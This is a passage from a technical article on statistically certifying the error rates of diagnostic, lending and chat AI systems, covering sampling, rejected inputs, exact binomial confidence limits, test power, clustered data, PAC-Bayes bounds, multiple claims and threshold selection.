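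The enriched sample also overstates how common the disease is. Among the 500 people recruited without enrichment, 97 (19.4%) had the disease, but Abràmoff and colleagues call their sample representative and put the prevalence at 23.8%. Combining the 19.4% prevalence with the corrected specificity and the main analysis's sensitivity of 87.2% gives an overall error rate of about 10.0%, compared with the raw 11.0%.

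Weighting cannot correct for a kind of patient who is missing from the sample. If the test included nobody with cataracts, there are no results for cataract patients to weight. Kinds of patient that are present but very rare in the sample get large weights, so a handful of cases can dominate the estimate.

### Photographs the system refuses to read

Some systems reject inputs that fail a quality check, so the developer's software affects which cases count toward the error rate. The FDA's draft illustrates the problem with two hypothetical devices that use a phone camera to detect a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but device A rejects more images than device B. Many of the images that only A rejects may be of good quality but hard to diagnose.

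In an invented example, each device receives the same 1,000 photographs, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The model is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and all the rejected photographs are hard.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 150 | 50 |
| Photographs answered | 850 | 950 |
| Errors on answered photographs | 55 | 85 |
| Error rate on answered photographs | 6.5% | 8.9% |
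| Error rate if every rejection is an error | 20.5% | 13.5% |

Device A has a lower error rate than the other device on the photographs it accepts, although both use the same diagnostic model. The FDA recommends checking what proportion of images a device rejects and running a worst-case analysis, which assumes that the model would have misclassified every rejected image. Under that assumption, Device A has the higher error rate. If neither device rejected any photographs, the model would misclassify 10% of them in both, so the worst-case analysis overstates the error rate of both devices, and overstates A's by more.

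The same analysis of the eye trial adds the 33 people whose photographs the program rejected, 10 of whom had the disease, and counts them as errors. Sensitivity falls from 87.4% to 83.2%, specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%, and the error rate rises from 11.0% to 14.4%. Another 40 people are missing from the trial's main figures because specialists had not completed their grading. Counting them as errors too raises the error rate to 18.3%. Among the excluded patients, 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those included. A clinic with many cataract patients should therefore expect more rejections than the trial had.

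Whether a rejection is an error depends on what the clinic does next. If it sends every rejected patient to an eye doctor, a rejection works like a positive result. The clinic catches the 10 people with the disease, and the 23 without it become false alarms, so the error rate is 13.3% and sensitivity is 88.0%. If the clinic sends rejected patients home, it misses the 10 who have the disease. A certificate should therefore give the rejection rate and the procedure for rejected patients along with the error rate. The auditor should also avoid cleaning the data beforehand, because the auditor's own exclusions would have the same effect as device A's. The FDA's draft recommends processing test data only in ways that represent the data the device will receive in use.

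### Past borrowers and present applicants

A bank's test sample usually comes from its archive of past loans, while the intended population is the people who will apply next. The archive leaves out rejected applicants, whose outcomes nobody observed. It also reflects how the bank found its customers. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of returning customers and 16% of new ones. If 80% of past borrowers were returning customers, the error rate in the archive is 8%. If the bank now gets half its applications from new customers through a comparison website, the model will be wrong on 11% of all applications, even if neither group's behavior changes.

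Weights can correct this, because the bank knows the mix of its current applicants, but they can't correct for a difference in time. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the loans made between 2020 and 2023 for testing and builds the model on the rest, both groups come from the same months, with the same interest rates and job market. An out-of-time sample consists of loans made after the development period, for example in 2024. It is a harder and more realistic test, because the bank will always use the model on loans made later than those in its training data.

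Even this sample will be old, because outcomes take time to observe. At the end of 2026, a bank certifying a model that predicts default within two years can test it only on loans made by the end of 2024. If the bank uses the model until the end of 2028, the last applicants will arrive four years after the last test loan was made. Testing on a single year also has the same limitation as testing at a single hospital, since the error rate may differ elsewhere. Fifty thousand loans from 2024 would give a very precise error rate for that year, but they cover only one set of economic conditions. The bank would need loans from several years to see how much the error rate varies.

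### A chat system that accepts any question

A patient can type anything into a medical chat system, so it is unclear whether an intended population exists. The FDA noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that a patient's free-text description may be a combination that never came up in development. The agency went further in an August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). It wrote that regulators have traditionally relied on testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that for these devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

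The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of test cases and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. If graders fail 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn conversations, the estimate is 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, whether patients could have typed a million different messages or an unlimited number. The number of possible conversations is therefore a weaker objection to sampling than it looks. The same objection would apply to retinal photographs, since the number of possible photographs is also astronomically large and no two patients supply the same one.

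The size of the range matters if the regulator wants assurance about rare and dangerous questions. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular kind of overdose, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Testers have to write such cases deliberately, which is a form of enrichment. They can weight the results only if they know how often the cases occur in practice.

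A more serious objection is that there may be no population to sample before release. The people who will use the system haven't yet asked it anything, and what they ask will depend on how well it answers. Patients who come to trust it may ask it about more serious problems. Each reply also affects the user's next message, so the natural unit to sample is a whole conversation. The system therefore helps produce the conversations the auditor uses to test it.

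The discussion paper includes some tests that are closer to real use. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists tests on real patients' past inputs, conversations with standardised patients (actors, as Innolitics explains), and shadow deployment, in which the system runs in a clinic but its outputs are kept out of patients' care. Each still differs from real use. Patients wrote the past messages to people, and may write differently to a machine. Actors follow cases that somebody chose. In a shadow deployment, the patient never sees the system's reply and so can't respond to it. A supervised pilot with real patients avoids all three problems, but exposes those patients to mistakes before anyone knows the error rate.

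The FDA is also considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The argument, as reported in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is that nobody tests a medical student on every situation that could arise in a career. An exam can show that a system has certain skills, but like a public benchmark it is not a sample of patients' questions. Scores can also drop when the questions change slightly. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites a study in which subtle changes to programming problems lowered the performance of 51 models by 39.4% on average. Those models are now old, and programming isn't medicine, but the result is a reason to confirm exam scores on patients' own questions. The FDA's discussion paper proposes such a step, but it is not draft or final guidance.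 It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Developers can make the problem easier by narrowing the system's job. Innolitics points to a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. One test proposed in the discussion paper checks whether a system stays within its scope and also counts refusing too much as a failure. Patients can still ask about other things, so off-topic messages belong in the population, and the right response to them is to decline or to refer the patient to someone else.

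With these restrictions, a chat system can have an intended population, such as the conversations that adult patients of certain clinics start about their diabetes medication over a stated period. An auditor could sample those conversations once a pilot is running. "Any question from anyone" does not specify how often each question occurs, which the formula for R(f) requires, so no test can certify an error rate for it.

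## From a test sample to an upper limit on the error rate

An auditor runs a fixed system on a random sample of n cases and counts the errors, k, by comparing its outputs with a reference standard. Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 for calculating an upper limit on the error rate from k and n. Most statistical packages offer it as the "exact" method, and it produced the 13% limit for the eye program.

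### The largest rate that could explain so few errors

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but a system with a true rate of 6% could also make 50 or fewer errors if the sample happened to be easy. The auditor therefore calculates how likely 50 or fewer errors would be at each possible true rate.

If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly i errors in n cases is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are wrong. Adding this up from i = 0 to i = k gives the chance of k errors or fewer.

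| True error rate | Chance of 50 or fewer errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | 54% |
| 6.0% | 10% |
| 6.3% | 5% |
| 7.0% | 0.6% |

The upper confidence limit U is the rate at which this chance has fallen to δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

With δ at 5%, the limit for 50 errors in 1,000 is 6.3%. At any higher rate, so few errors would be a surprise.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the true error rate is 7%. The limit comes out below 7% only if the test finds 56 errors or fewer, which happens about 4.4% of the time. The same argument works for every other true rate, so the auditor can rely on the procedure without knowing the true rate.

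No simple formula solves the equation for U, but a spreadsheet can. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, U is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Thulin also derives a close approximation. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence,

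U ≈ p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) + [2(½ − p̂)z² + 2 − p̂]/(3n).

For 50 errors in 1,000 this gives 6.28%, and the exact answer is 6.29%.

### Quicker formulas

Papers on machine learning often use Hoeffding's inequality instead, because it fits on one line:

U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the same 50 errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 5% + 3.9% = 8.9%. The margin of 3.9 percentage points doesn't depend on the number of errors, so it would be the same for 500. But the observed rate varies less over repeated tests of 1,000 cases when the true rate is 5% (a standard deviation of 0.7 points) than when it is 50% (1.6 points). Hoeffding's inequality always allows for the variation at 50%, so an auditor who kept observing 5% errors would need about 9,000 cases instead of 1,000 to reach a limit of 6.3% with it.

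A sharper inequality, the Chernoff bound, takes the error rate into account. It uses a measure of how far apart two rates are,

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and sets U at the point above k/n where kl(k/n, U) = ln(1/δ)/n. Here that gives 6.9%, which is much better but still above the exact figure. Langford compares the methods at a high error rate, 38 errors in 100. The 90% interval runs from 26% to 50% by the Hoeffding-type formula and from 30% to 47% by the exact calculation. The gap matters more for good systems, because the exact method's advantage grows as the error rate approaches zero.

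Hoeffding's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, so an auditor can use it when graders rate each answer's harm on a scale, where the coin-tossing argument doesn't work.

The formula in most introductory textbooks errs in the other direction. It approximates the error count with a bell curve and uses only the first two terms of Thulin's approximation. For 50 errors in 1,000 it gives 6.1%, which is slightly too low. With no errors it gives a limit of 0%. If a system's true error rate is 0.5%, a test of 200 cases will find no errors 37% of the time, so a limit that should hold in 95% of such tests is wrong in at least 37% of them. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that the textbook rules about when the formula is safe "cannot be trusted".

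For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend two other approximations, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. These are shorter than the exact interval and contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but for some true rates they do so less often. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and Thulin notes that some regulators insist on it for this reason. By Thulin's calculation, an exact upper limit is on average only 1/(2n) above the best approximate ones, or 0.05 percentage points in a test of 1,000 cases. For a two-sided interval five percentage points wide around a rate of 5%, the exact method needs 329 cases, about 40 more than the Jeffreys method, which a regulator can reasonably ask for.

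### When the test finds no errors

With k = 0 the sum has only one term, and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln δ. For small U, ln(1 − U) is very nearly −U, so

U ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 300 cases with no errors is enough to certify an error rate of at most 1%.

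The rule also shows how quickly the required sample grows as the error limit falls. An auditor needs 2,995 error-free cases to certify at most one error in 1,000, and 29,956 to certify at most one in 10,000. If three specialists each spend two minutes on every case, establishing the reference standard for the larger sample alone takes about 3,000 hours of their time. Certifying much lower error rates by sampling soon becomes impossible in practice.

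The system must also make no errors on those 29,956 cases. If it makes one, the auditor needs about 47,400 cases to support the same limit. Even a system whose true error rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 29,956 cases.

Collecting the other 17,500 cases after a single error lowers the confidence below 95%, because it gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of exactly one in 10,000 passes the first test 5% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it makes one error in the first test and none in the extension, so it passes 7.6% of the time in all. An auditor who wants the option of extending the test has to plan for it and use a stricter limit at each stage.

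### The chance that a good system passes

The confidence level protects the regulator against approving a bad system. A developer worries instead that a good system will fail because the test was too small. The power of the test is the chance that a system with a given true error rate passes.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the exact chance that a system passes. The auditor first finds the largest number of errors that still gives an upper limit at or below the permitted rate α. The chance of passing is then the probability that a system with true error rate r makes no more than that number of errors.

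Suppose the permitted rate is 5% and the system's true rate is 3%. A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence:

n ≈ [(1.645√(α(1 − α)) + 0.842√(r(1 − r)))/(α − r)]² = 630.

By exact calculation, a system tested on 630 cases can make at most 22 errors and still pass, because 23 would push the upper limit on its error rate above 5%. Its observed error rate must therefore be 3.5% or less, well below the 5% being certified. A system with a true error rate of 3% passes 80.3% of the time.

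| True error rate | Chance of passing a 5% limit with 630 cases |
|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% |
| 3% | 80% |
| 4% | 30% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 6% | 0.3% |

The permitted number of errors is a whole number, so the chance of passing doesn't rise smoothly with the size of the test. The smallest test that gives an 80% chance of passing has 601 cases and allows 21 errors. A test with 610 cases still allows only 21 errors, so the chance drops to 78%. A developer should therefore calculate the exact chance of passing before choosing a test size.

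The number of test cases needed depends mostly on how far the system's true error rate is below the permitted rate. If the true rate were 2%, about 235 cases would give an 80% chance of passing, but at 4% the test would need about 2,700. In a more extreme example from Priye and colleagues, with a limit of 10% and 99.9% confidence, a system with a true rate of 5% needs 450 cases for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 9% needs 13,407. They use this high confidence level because they are certifying fifty claims at once. A developer who expects the system to be only just good enough is usually better off improving it than paying for the larger test.

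In its draft, the FDA asks developers to justify their sample size by its statistical power and to fix the criteria for success before the study begins. The agency normally uses two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side and so are stricter than the one-sided 95% limits used here. Switching to the two-sided interval raises the upper limit for 50 errors in 1,000 cases from 6.3% to 6.5%, and increases the size of the test in the example from about 630 cases to about 800.

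A bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of any sample size, so a small test does not in itself endanger the public. But a developer whose good system fails will want to try again, and if regulators allow repeated attempts, bad systems will also get more chances to pass.

### Cases that resemble each other

Everything so far assumes that the cases are independent. Like loans to workers at one factory, images from one hospital may not be independent, for instance if the hospital's camera is badly adjusted. Suppose the 1,000 cases are images from ten hospitals, 100 from each.

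The usual measure of the dependence is the within-site correlation, ρ, which is 0 if images from one site are no more alike in their errors than images from different sites, and 1 if a site's images are all right or all wrong together. Score each image 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The total for m independent images has variance mσ². With correlation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the second figure by the first gives the design effect:

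1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 images per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 1,000 images are therefore equivalent to 1,000/5.95, or about 168, independent images. If the system is wrong on 5% of the images, the upper limit is about 8.7%, instead of the 6.3% it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

With an average error rate of 5%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that error rates differ greatly between hospitals. The correlation would be about 0.05 if eight hospitals had error rates of 2.5% and two had rates of 15%. If the correlation were 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 500 cases.

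As the number of images per hospital grows, the effective number of cases approaches but never exceeds the number of hospitals divided by ρ, which here is 10/0.05 = 200. Spreading the original 1,000 images over 100 hospitals, ten from each, would give 690 effective cases. An auditor with a fixed labelling budget should therefore usually add hospitals before adding images per hospital.

The same thing happens within a patient, whose two eyes or repeated scans tend to share the same difficulties. The FDA warns in its draft that ignoring this can make confidence intervals too narrow. Loans can be correlated through the economy, which is a much larger problem for bank supervisors.

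The draft names the bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, as one remedy. In the version for clustered data, the auditor draws ten hospitals at random from the ten in the test, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor includes all of a hospital's images each time it is drawn, then computes the error rate. After repeating this several thousand times, the auditor sets the upper limit at the value that 95% of the results do not exceed. This method needs no estimate of ρ, because resampling whole hospitals accounts for the differences between them.

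The bootstrap works well with several hundred patients who each have a few scans. It works badly with a handful of hospitals, because it can only resample the hospitals in the test. Suppose three hospitals of equal size have error rates of 2%, 4% and 9%. No resample can average more than 9%, and the bootstrap limit is 7.3%. A t-interval, the standard method for a few roughly bell-shaped measurements, treats the three rates as three observations and gives a limit of 11.1%. Even with ten hospitals, the bootstrap's margin is about 15% smaller than the t-interval's. If no hospital in the test had any errors, every resample has an error rate of zero, so the bootstrap limit is also zero.

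An auditor with only three sites can't say much about hospitals in general by any of these methods, but can limit the certificate to patients at those three hospitals. If the test samples each hospital in proportion to its share of those patients, differences between hospitals no longer add sampling error, and the ordinary limit applies. A buyer at a fourth hospital then knows that the certificate doesn't cover patients there.

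### What the 95% refers to

In the statement "at most 6.3%, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes how reliably the procedure produces correct limits. The calculation doesn't show that there is a 95% probability that the system's error rate is at most 6.3%. That probability also depends on what kind of system was likely to come up for testing.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to the 630-case test, 900 with a true error rate just above 5% and 100 with a rate of 3%. About 40 of the first group and 80 of the second pass, so a third of the certified systems exceed the 5% limit even though the test has 95% confidence. If the proportions were reversed, fewer than one in a hundred certified systems would exceed it. For the same reason, a diagnostic program's positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is.

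A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the error rate itself, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. A convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which has roughly the same effect as having already seen *a* errors and *b* correct answers. After *k* errors in *n* cases, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, and its 95th percentile is the Bayesian upper limit.

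| Prior | Limit after 0 errors in 100 | Limit after 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact method) | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Uniform: all rates equally plausible (a = 1, b = 1) | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| An optimistic vendor (a = 2, b = 198) | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| A sceptical regulator (a = 10, b = 90) | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Thulin shows why the exact limit and the uniform-prior limit are almost the same. The exact limit is what the uniform prior would give if the test had contained one fewer correct answer, so it is in effect the Bayesian limit without the prior's information. The exact limit is still not a statement of probability, but a reader who had no idea of the error rate beforehand can treat it as one without being far wrong.

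In the last two rows, the vendor's and regulator's limits differ by 6.2 percentage points after 100 clean cases, even though both come from the same evidence. After 1,000 clean cases, they differ by 1.3 points. Priors therefore matter most when tests are small, which is also when a developer has the most reason to want one. A prior can be legitimate, for instance when an earlier version of the same system has a long record on similar patients. But the regulator has to judge whether the old record applies to the new version and agree to the prior before the test. The exact limit avoids this dispute, which is a good reason to use it when the two sides have different interests.

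### Why not use the training data?

Held-out cases are expensive, and the developers can't train the system on them. The developers already have a large set of labelled training cases, but a low error rate on those isn't enough to certify the system, because a large model can memorise them and make no errors on them, however often it errs on new cases. The coin-tossing argument fails for the training cases because the developers chose f after seeing them.

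A developer can still compute a valid limit by including a penalty for choosing among many models. In the simplest version, which Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, the developer assigns every possible model a share of the risk δ before seeing any data. A model c with share P(c) then gets the exact binomial limit on its training errors, calculated with δP(c) in place of δ. The shares can be based on length, for example, with a model that takes b bits to write down getting a share of 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose a network makes no errors on 60,000 training cases. If it takes a million bits to describe, its limit is 99.999%. To get a limit of 5%, the network would have to fit in about 4,400 bits, the size of a short paragraph of text.

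PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") are a more refined version. The developer fixes a distribution P over models before training and arrives at another distribution, Q, afterwards. The penalty depends on how far training has moved Q from P, which statisticians measure by a quantity written KL(Q‖P). A common form says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training cases,

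kl(training error, true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N.

Here kl is the same measure as in the Chernoff bound, and the two errors are averages over models drawn from Q. The bound therefore applies to a system that picks a model at random from Q for each case. A regulator wants to certify one locked model, and applying the bound to that model requires a further assumption.

Even when training changes nothing, so that KL(Q‖P) is zero, the PAC-Bayes formula gives a looser limit than a test set does. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, it gives 8.0%, compared with 6.9% for the Chernoff bound and 6.3% for the exact method. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked whether a better formula could close the gap. They used machine learning to tune every part of the bound and the learning method on simple artificial problems with roughly 30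 to 60 cases. Training-set bounds should be most attractive for datasets this small, because holding cases back for testing harms the model. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but the exact binomial limit on held-out cases still gave better guarantees. Foong and colleagues conclude that standard PAC-Bayes bounds would need a new kind of proof to match it.

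In experiments on real data, held-out tests mostly gave tighter limits on the error rate. Langford tried a PAC-Bayes bound on eight datasets of 145 to 1,428 cases. It gave useful limits, but they were looser than those from a test on 30% of the data, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all the data. For decision trees, a simpler kind of model, a version of the Occam's Razor bound sometimes gave a tighter limit than a held-out test on the smaller datasets.

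For neural networks the gap is much wider. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a new bound on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Older PAC-Bayes bounds exceed 100% on MNIST once a network has about 100,000 parameters. The new bound does not grow with the number of parameters, and it certifies an error rate of at most 8.8% to 9.4% for networks with up to 4.2 million. This is real progress, because most bounds in the field used to be too loose to be informative. But the same networks misclassified only 0.8% to 1.0% of the test images, and from those results the exact method gives upper limits of about 1.0% to 1.2%. An auditor could certify 9% with only 32 held-out images if the network classified all of them correctly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all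 the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

Even if training-set bounds became as tight as those from a held-out test, auditors would have a practical reason to prefer the test. A training-set bound holds only if the training cases were a random sample from the intended population and the developer fixed P before looking at them. Developers usually train on whatever data they can get, and often start from a model that someone else trained on different data. The auditor would have to take the developer's word that both conditions were met. A held-out test avoids this problem because the auditor can draw the sample.

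## One test sample, many claims: subgroups, thresholds and new versions

The upper confidence limit holds only if the developers finalized the system before they saw the test cases. In practice, one sample often has to serve several purposes. A developer compares candidate models on it, a hospital asks for separate figures for men and women, and next year's version needs testing too. Each extra use is another chance to get a good result by luck, so the auditor has to count the uses and adjust the limit for them.

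### The best of twenty models

The 630-case test in the previous section certifies an error rate of at most 5% if a system makes no more than 22 errors. A model whose true error rate is just over 5% passes it 4.45% of the time. Suppose a developer has twenty such models, runs them all on the same 630 cases and submits the one with the fewest errors. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is

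1 − (1 − 0.0445)²⁰ ≈ 60%.

The selected model will typically have a measured error rate of about 3.5%, although it is no better than the other nineteen. Real candidates tend to make many of the same mistakes, which lowers the 60%, and twenty near-copies of one model would mostly pass or fail together. The chance of a false pass is also lower when the models are much worse. Picking the best of twenty models whose true rate is 6% raises that chance from 0.3% to about 6%.

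The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of models. The chance that at least one bad model passes is at most the sum of their separate chances of passing, whether or not their mistakes overlap, so twenty tests at 0.25% each keep the total at or below 5%. With 630 cases, however, a model may now make only 16 errors, and a good model with a true error rate of 3% passes about 30% of the time instead of 80%. Getting back to 80% takes roughly 1,400 cases. Choosing among the models on separate data and using the test sample once, on the winner, usually takes fewer cases.

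### Sealed data and written plans

Keeping the test cases from the developers is called sequestration. In its draft, the FDA asks developers to describe how they do this, to record which version of the device ran on each patient, and to explain any difference between the tested and released versions.

Sealing the data doesn't stop people from choosing among analyses afterwards. If an analyst can handle unreadable photographs in two ways and define disease in three, the analyst has six error rates to choose from, and reporting the lowest is a smaller version of the twenty-model problem. The FDA therefore recommends that developers finish the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan before the validation study begins. This also applies to archived data, and the plan should then say how the developers will select and prepare the old records. Developers should also justify any test they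 repeat.

The plan has to specify how several claims combine, because that determines whether they need a correction. Suppose a system passes only if it meets a goal for sensitivity and another for specificity. If it falls short of either goal, it can pass only if the test for that goal wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time, so each test can use the full 5%. If meeting either goal is enough, a system that falls short of both has two chances to pass, and the auditor has to divide the 5% between the two tests. The auditor also has to divide the 5% when a program looks for five diseases and its maker will advertise whichever ones pass.

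### An average can hide a group

Suppose a system makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cataracts.

| | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cataracts | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| With cataracts | 100 | 23 | 23.0% | 31% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% |

The certificate of 6.3% is correct for the whole population, but on its own it guarantees only that the error rate for cataract patients is at most 63%, by the α/w formula from the first section. Separate results for the two groups give a clinic far more information, which it could use, for instance, to send cataract patients straight to an eye doctor.

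The FDA's draft asks for separate results by clinical site, by many of the patient and equipment characteristics it lists for representativeness, and sometimes by the user's skill. If a developer makes a specific claim about a group, the study needs enough patients from that group to support the claim statistically. Otherwise the draft asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in each group, so a subgroup figure is not necessarily a certified error rate.

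Luck can also make a system look worse on a group than it is. If an auditor examines fifty groups of 100 patients, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them, the highest observed rate will typically be about 10%. An auditor who finds a high error rate by searching through groups should confirm it on new cases from the same group before concluding that the system performs worse there.

### What fifty certificates cost

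Priye and colleagues calculated how many cases each group needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%, with at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is wrong.

| Groups | True error rate | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

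These figures come from an identity about the exact binomial limit. Let F(k; n, p) be the chance of k errors or fewer in n cases when the true rate is p, and let γ be the risk allowed for one group, which is 5% divided by the number of groups. Then

U ≤ α exactly when F(k; n, α) ≤ γ.

With k and n fixed, the chance of k or fewer errors falls as p rises, because its slope, −n C(n − 1, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, is negative. The limit U is the error rate at which this chance equals γ. So if the chance is at or below γ when p equals α, U is at most α.

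A system with a true error rate of r passes with probability F(e*; n, r), where e* is the largest number of errors a system can make and still pass. For one group and 179 cases, e* is 11, and a system with a true error rate of 5% passes about 81% of the time. For fifty groups, γ is 0.1%, and with 450 cases e* is 26.

The number of test cases needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from one group to 500 multiplies it by 3.4. The margin between the true error rate and the limit has a larger effect. Cutting that margin from five percentage points to one multiplies the cases needed per group by thirty, because they grow roughly with the inverse square of the margin.

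These are the numbers of cases needed within each group, so rare groups account for most of the expense. To get 450 cases from a group that makes up 1% of patients, the auditor would have to test about 45,000 random patients or oversample that group. The 80% chance of passing applies to each group separately, so on average ten of fifty equally good groups would fail to get a certificate. An 80% chance that all fifty pass would take roughly 900 cases per group.

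Merging small groups reduces the number of test cases needed, but a certificate for the merged group doesn't limit the error rate in each original group. Priye and colleagues merged groups of user requests by statistical similarity and measured the share of requests the system could answer under certificate. Forbidding merges across the dataset's named categories reduced that share by 17 to 25 percentage points, but they still advise keeping groups separate where the law or fairness requires it. A less drastic way to save cases is to divide the 5% unequally, giving more of it to groups that are close to passing. The guarantee still holds if the shares add up to no more than 5% and the auditor sets them without looking at the test results.

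### When the system may decline to answer

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer and can pass low-scoring cases to a person. The certified quantity is then

R(t) = Pr[f(X) ≠ Y, given that the score is at least t],

where t is the threshold for answering. Suppose the system that made 50 errors on 1,000 cases declines the 200 with the lowest scores, and 25 of its errors were among those. It now makes 25 errors in 800 answers, or 3.1%, with an upper limit of 4.3% if the developer fixed the threshold beforehand.

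The other 200 patients still need a decision. If doctors are wrong on 10% of these difficult cases, the clinic makes 45 errors per 1,000 patients, slightly fewer than the system would make alone. If doctors are wrong on 20% of them, the clinic makes 65, more than if the system had answered every case. A buyer therefore needs an estimate of how well people handle the cases the system declines, as well as the share it declines.

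Declining low-scoring cases helps only if those are the cases the system is likely to get wrong. It also shrinks the sample, because declined cases don't count in the test of answered ones. In one of Priye and colleagues' experiments, a language model that chose software tools to call could act on all requests when the certificate required 70% of its calls to be right, but on almost none when it required 90%.

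### Choosing the threshold with Learn then Test

Trying several thresholds on the test sample and keeping the best one is another case of choosing among models. Learn then Test, a procedure by Angelopoulos and colleagues, allows this choice without losing the guarantee. The developer lists the candidate thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration sample (the labelled cases used to choose among them). For each threshold, the auditor tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α, using the binomial chance F(k; n, α) as the p-value. The auditor applies a correction that keeps the chance of any false approval at or below δ. The developer may then use any threshold that passes.

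A version called fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The auditor starts with the strictest threshold and works towards the loosest, testing each at the full δ of 5% and stopping at the first failure. The example below uses the same 1,000 cases and a limit of 5%.

| Lowest score answered | Cases answered | Errors | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 4 | 12 | Pass |
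| 0.8 | 630 | 12 | 22 | Pass |
| 0.7 | 800 | 25 | 29 | Pass |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 50 | 38 | Fail |

The developer can set the threshold at 0.7 and answer 80% of cases. This is valid without a correction. Suppose 0.7 is actually the first threshold on the list whose error rate exceeds 5%. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if 0.7 passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument works whichever threshold is the first bad one.

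With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, every approved threshold has an error rate of at most α across the answered cases as a group. This guarantee requires that the list of thresholds, its order and the scoring method were all settled beforehand, and that the calibration cases come from the intended population.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with the set large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. In a common version, the developer takes 99 cases with known answers and gives each a score, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. For a 90% guarantee, the developer finds the 90th smallest of the 99 scores and calls it q. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose score would be at most q.

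The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model's lists are long. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore falls in the first 90 places at least 90% of the time. When it does, the list includes the true diagnosis. Other versions reweight the calibration cases to allow for known changes in the population.

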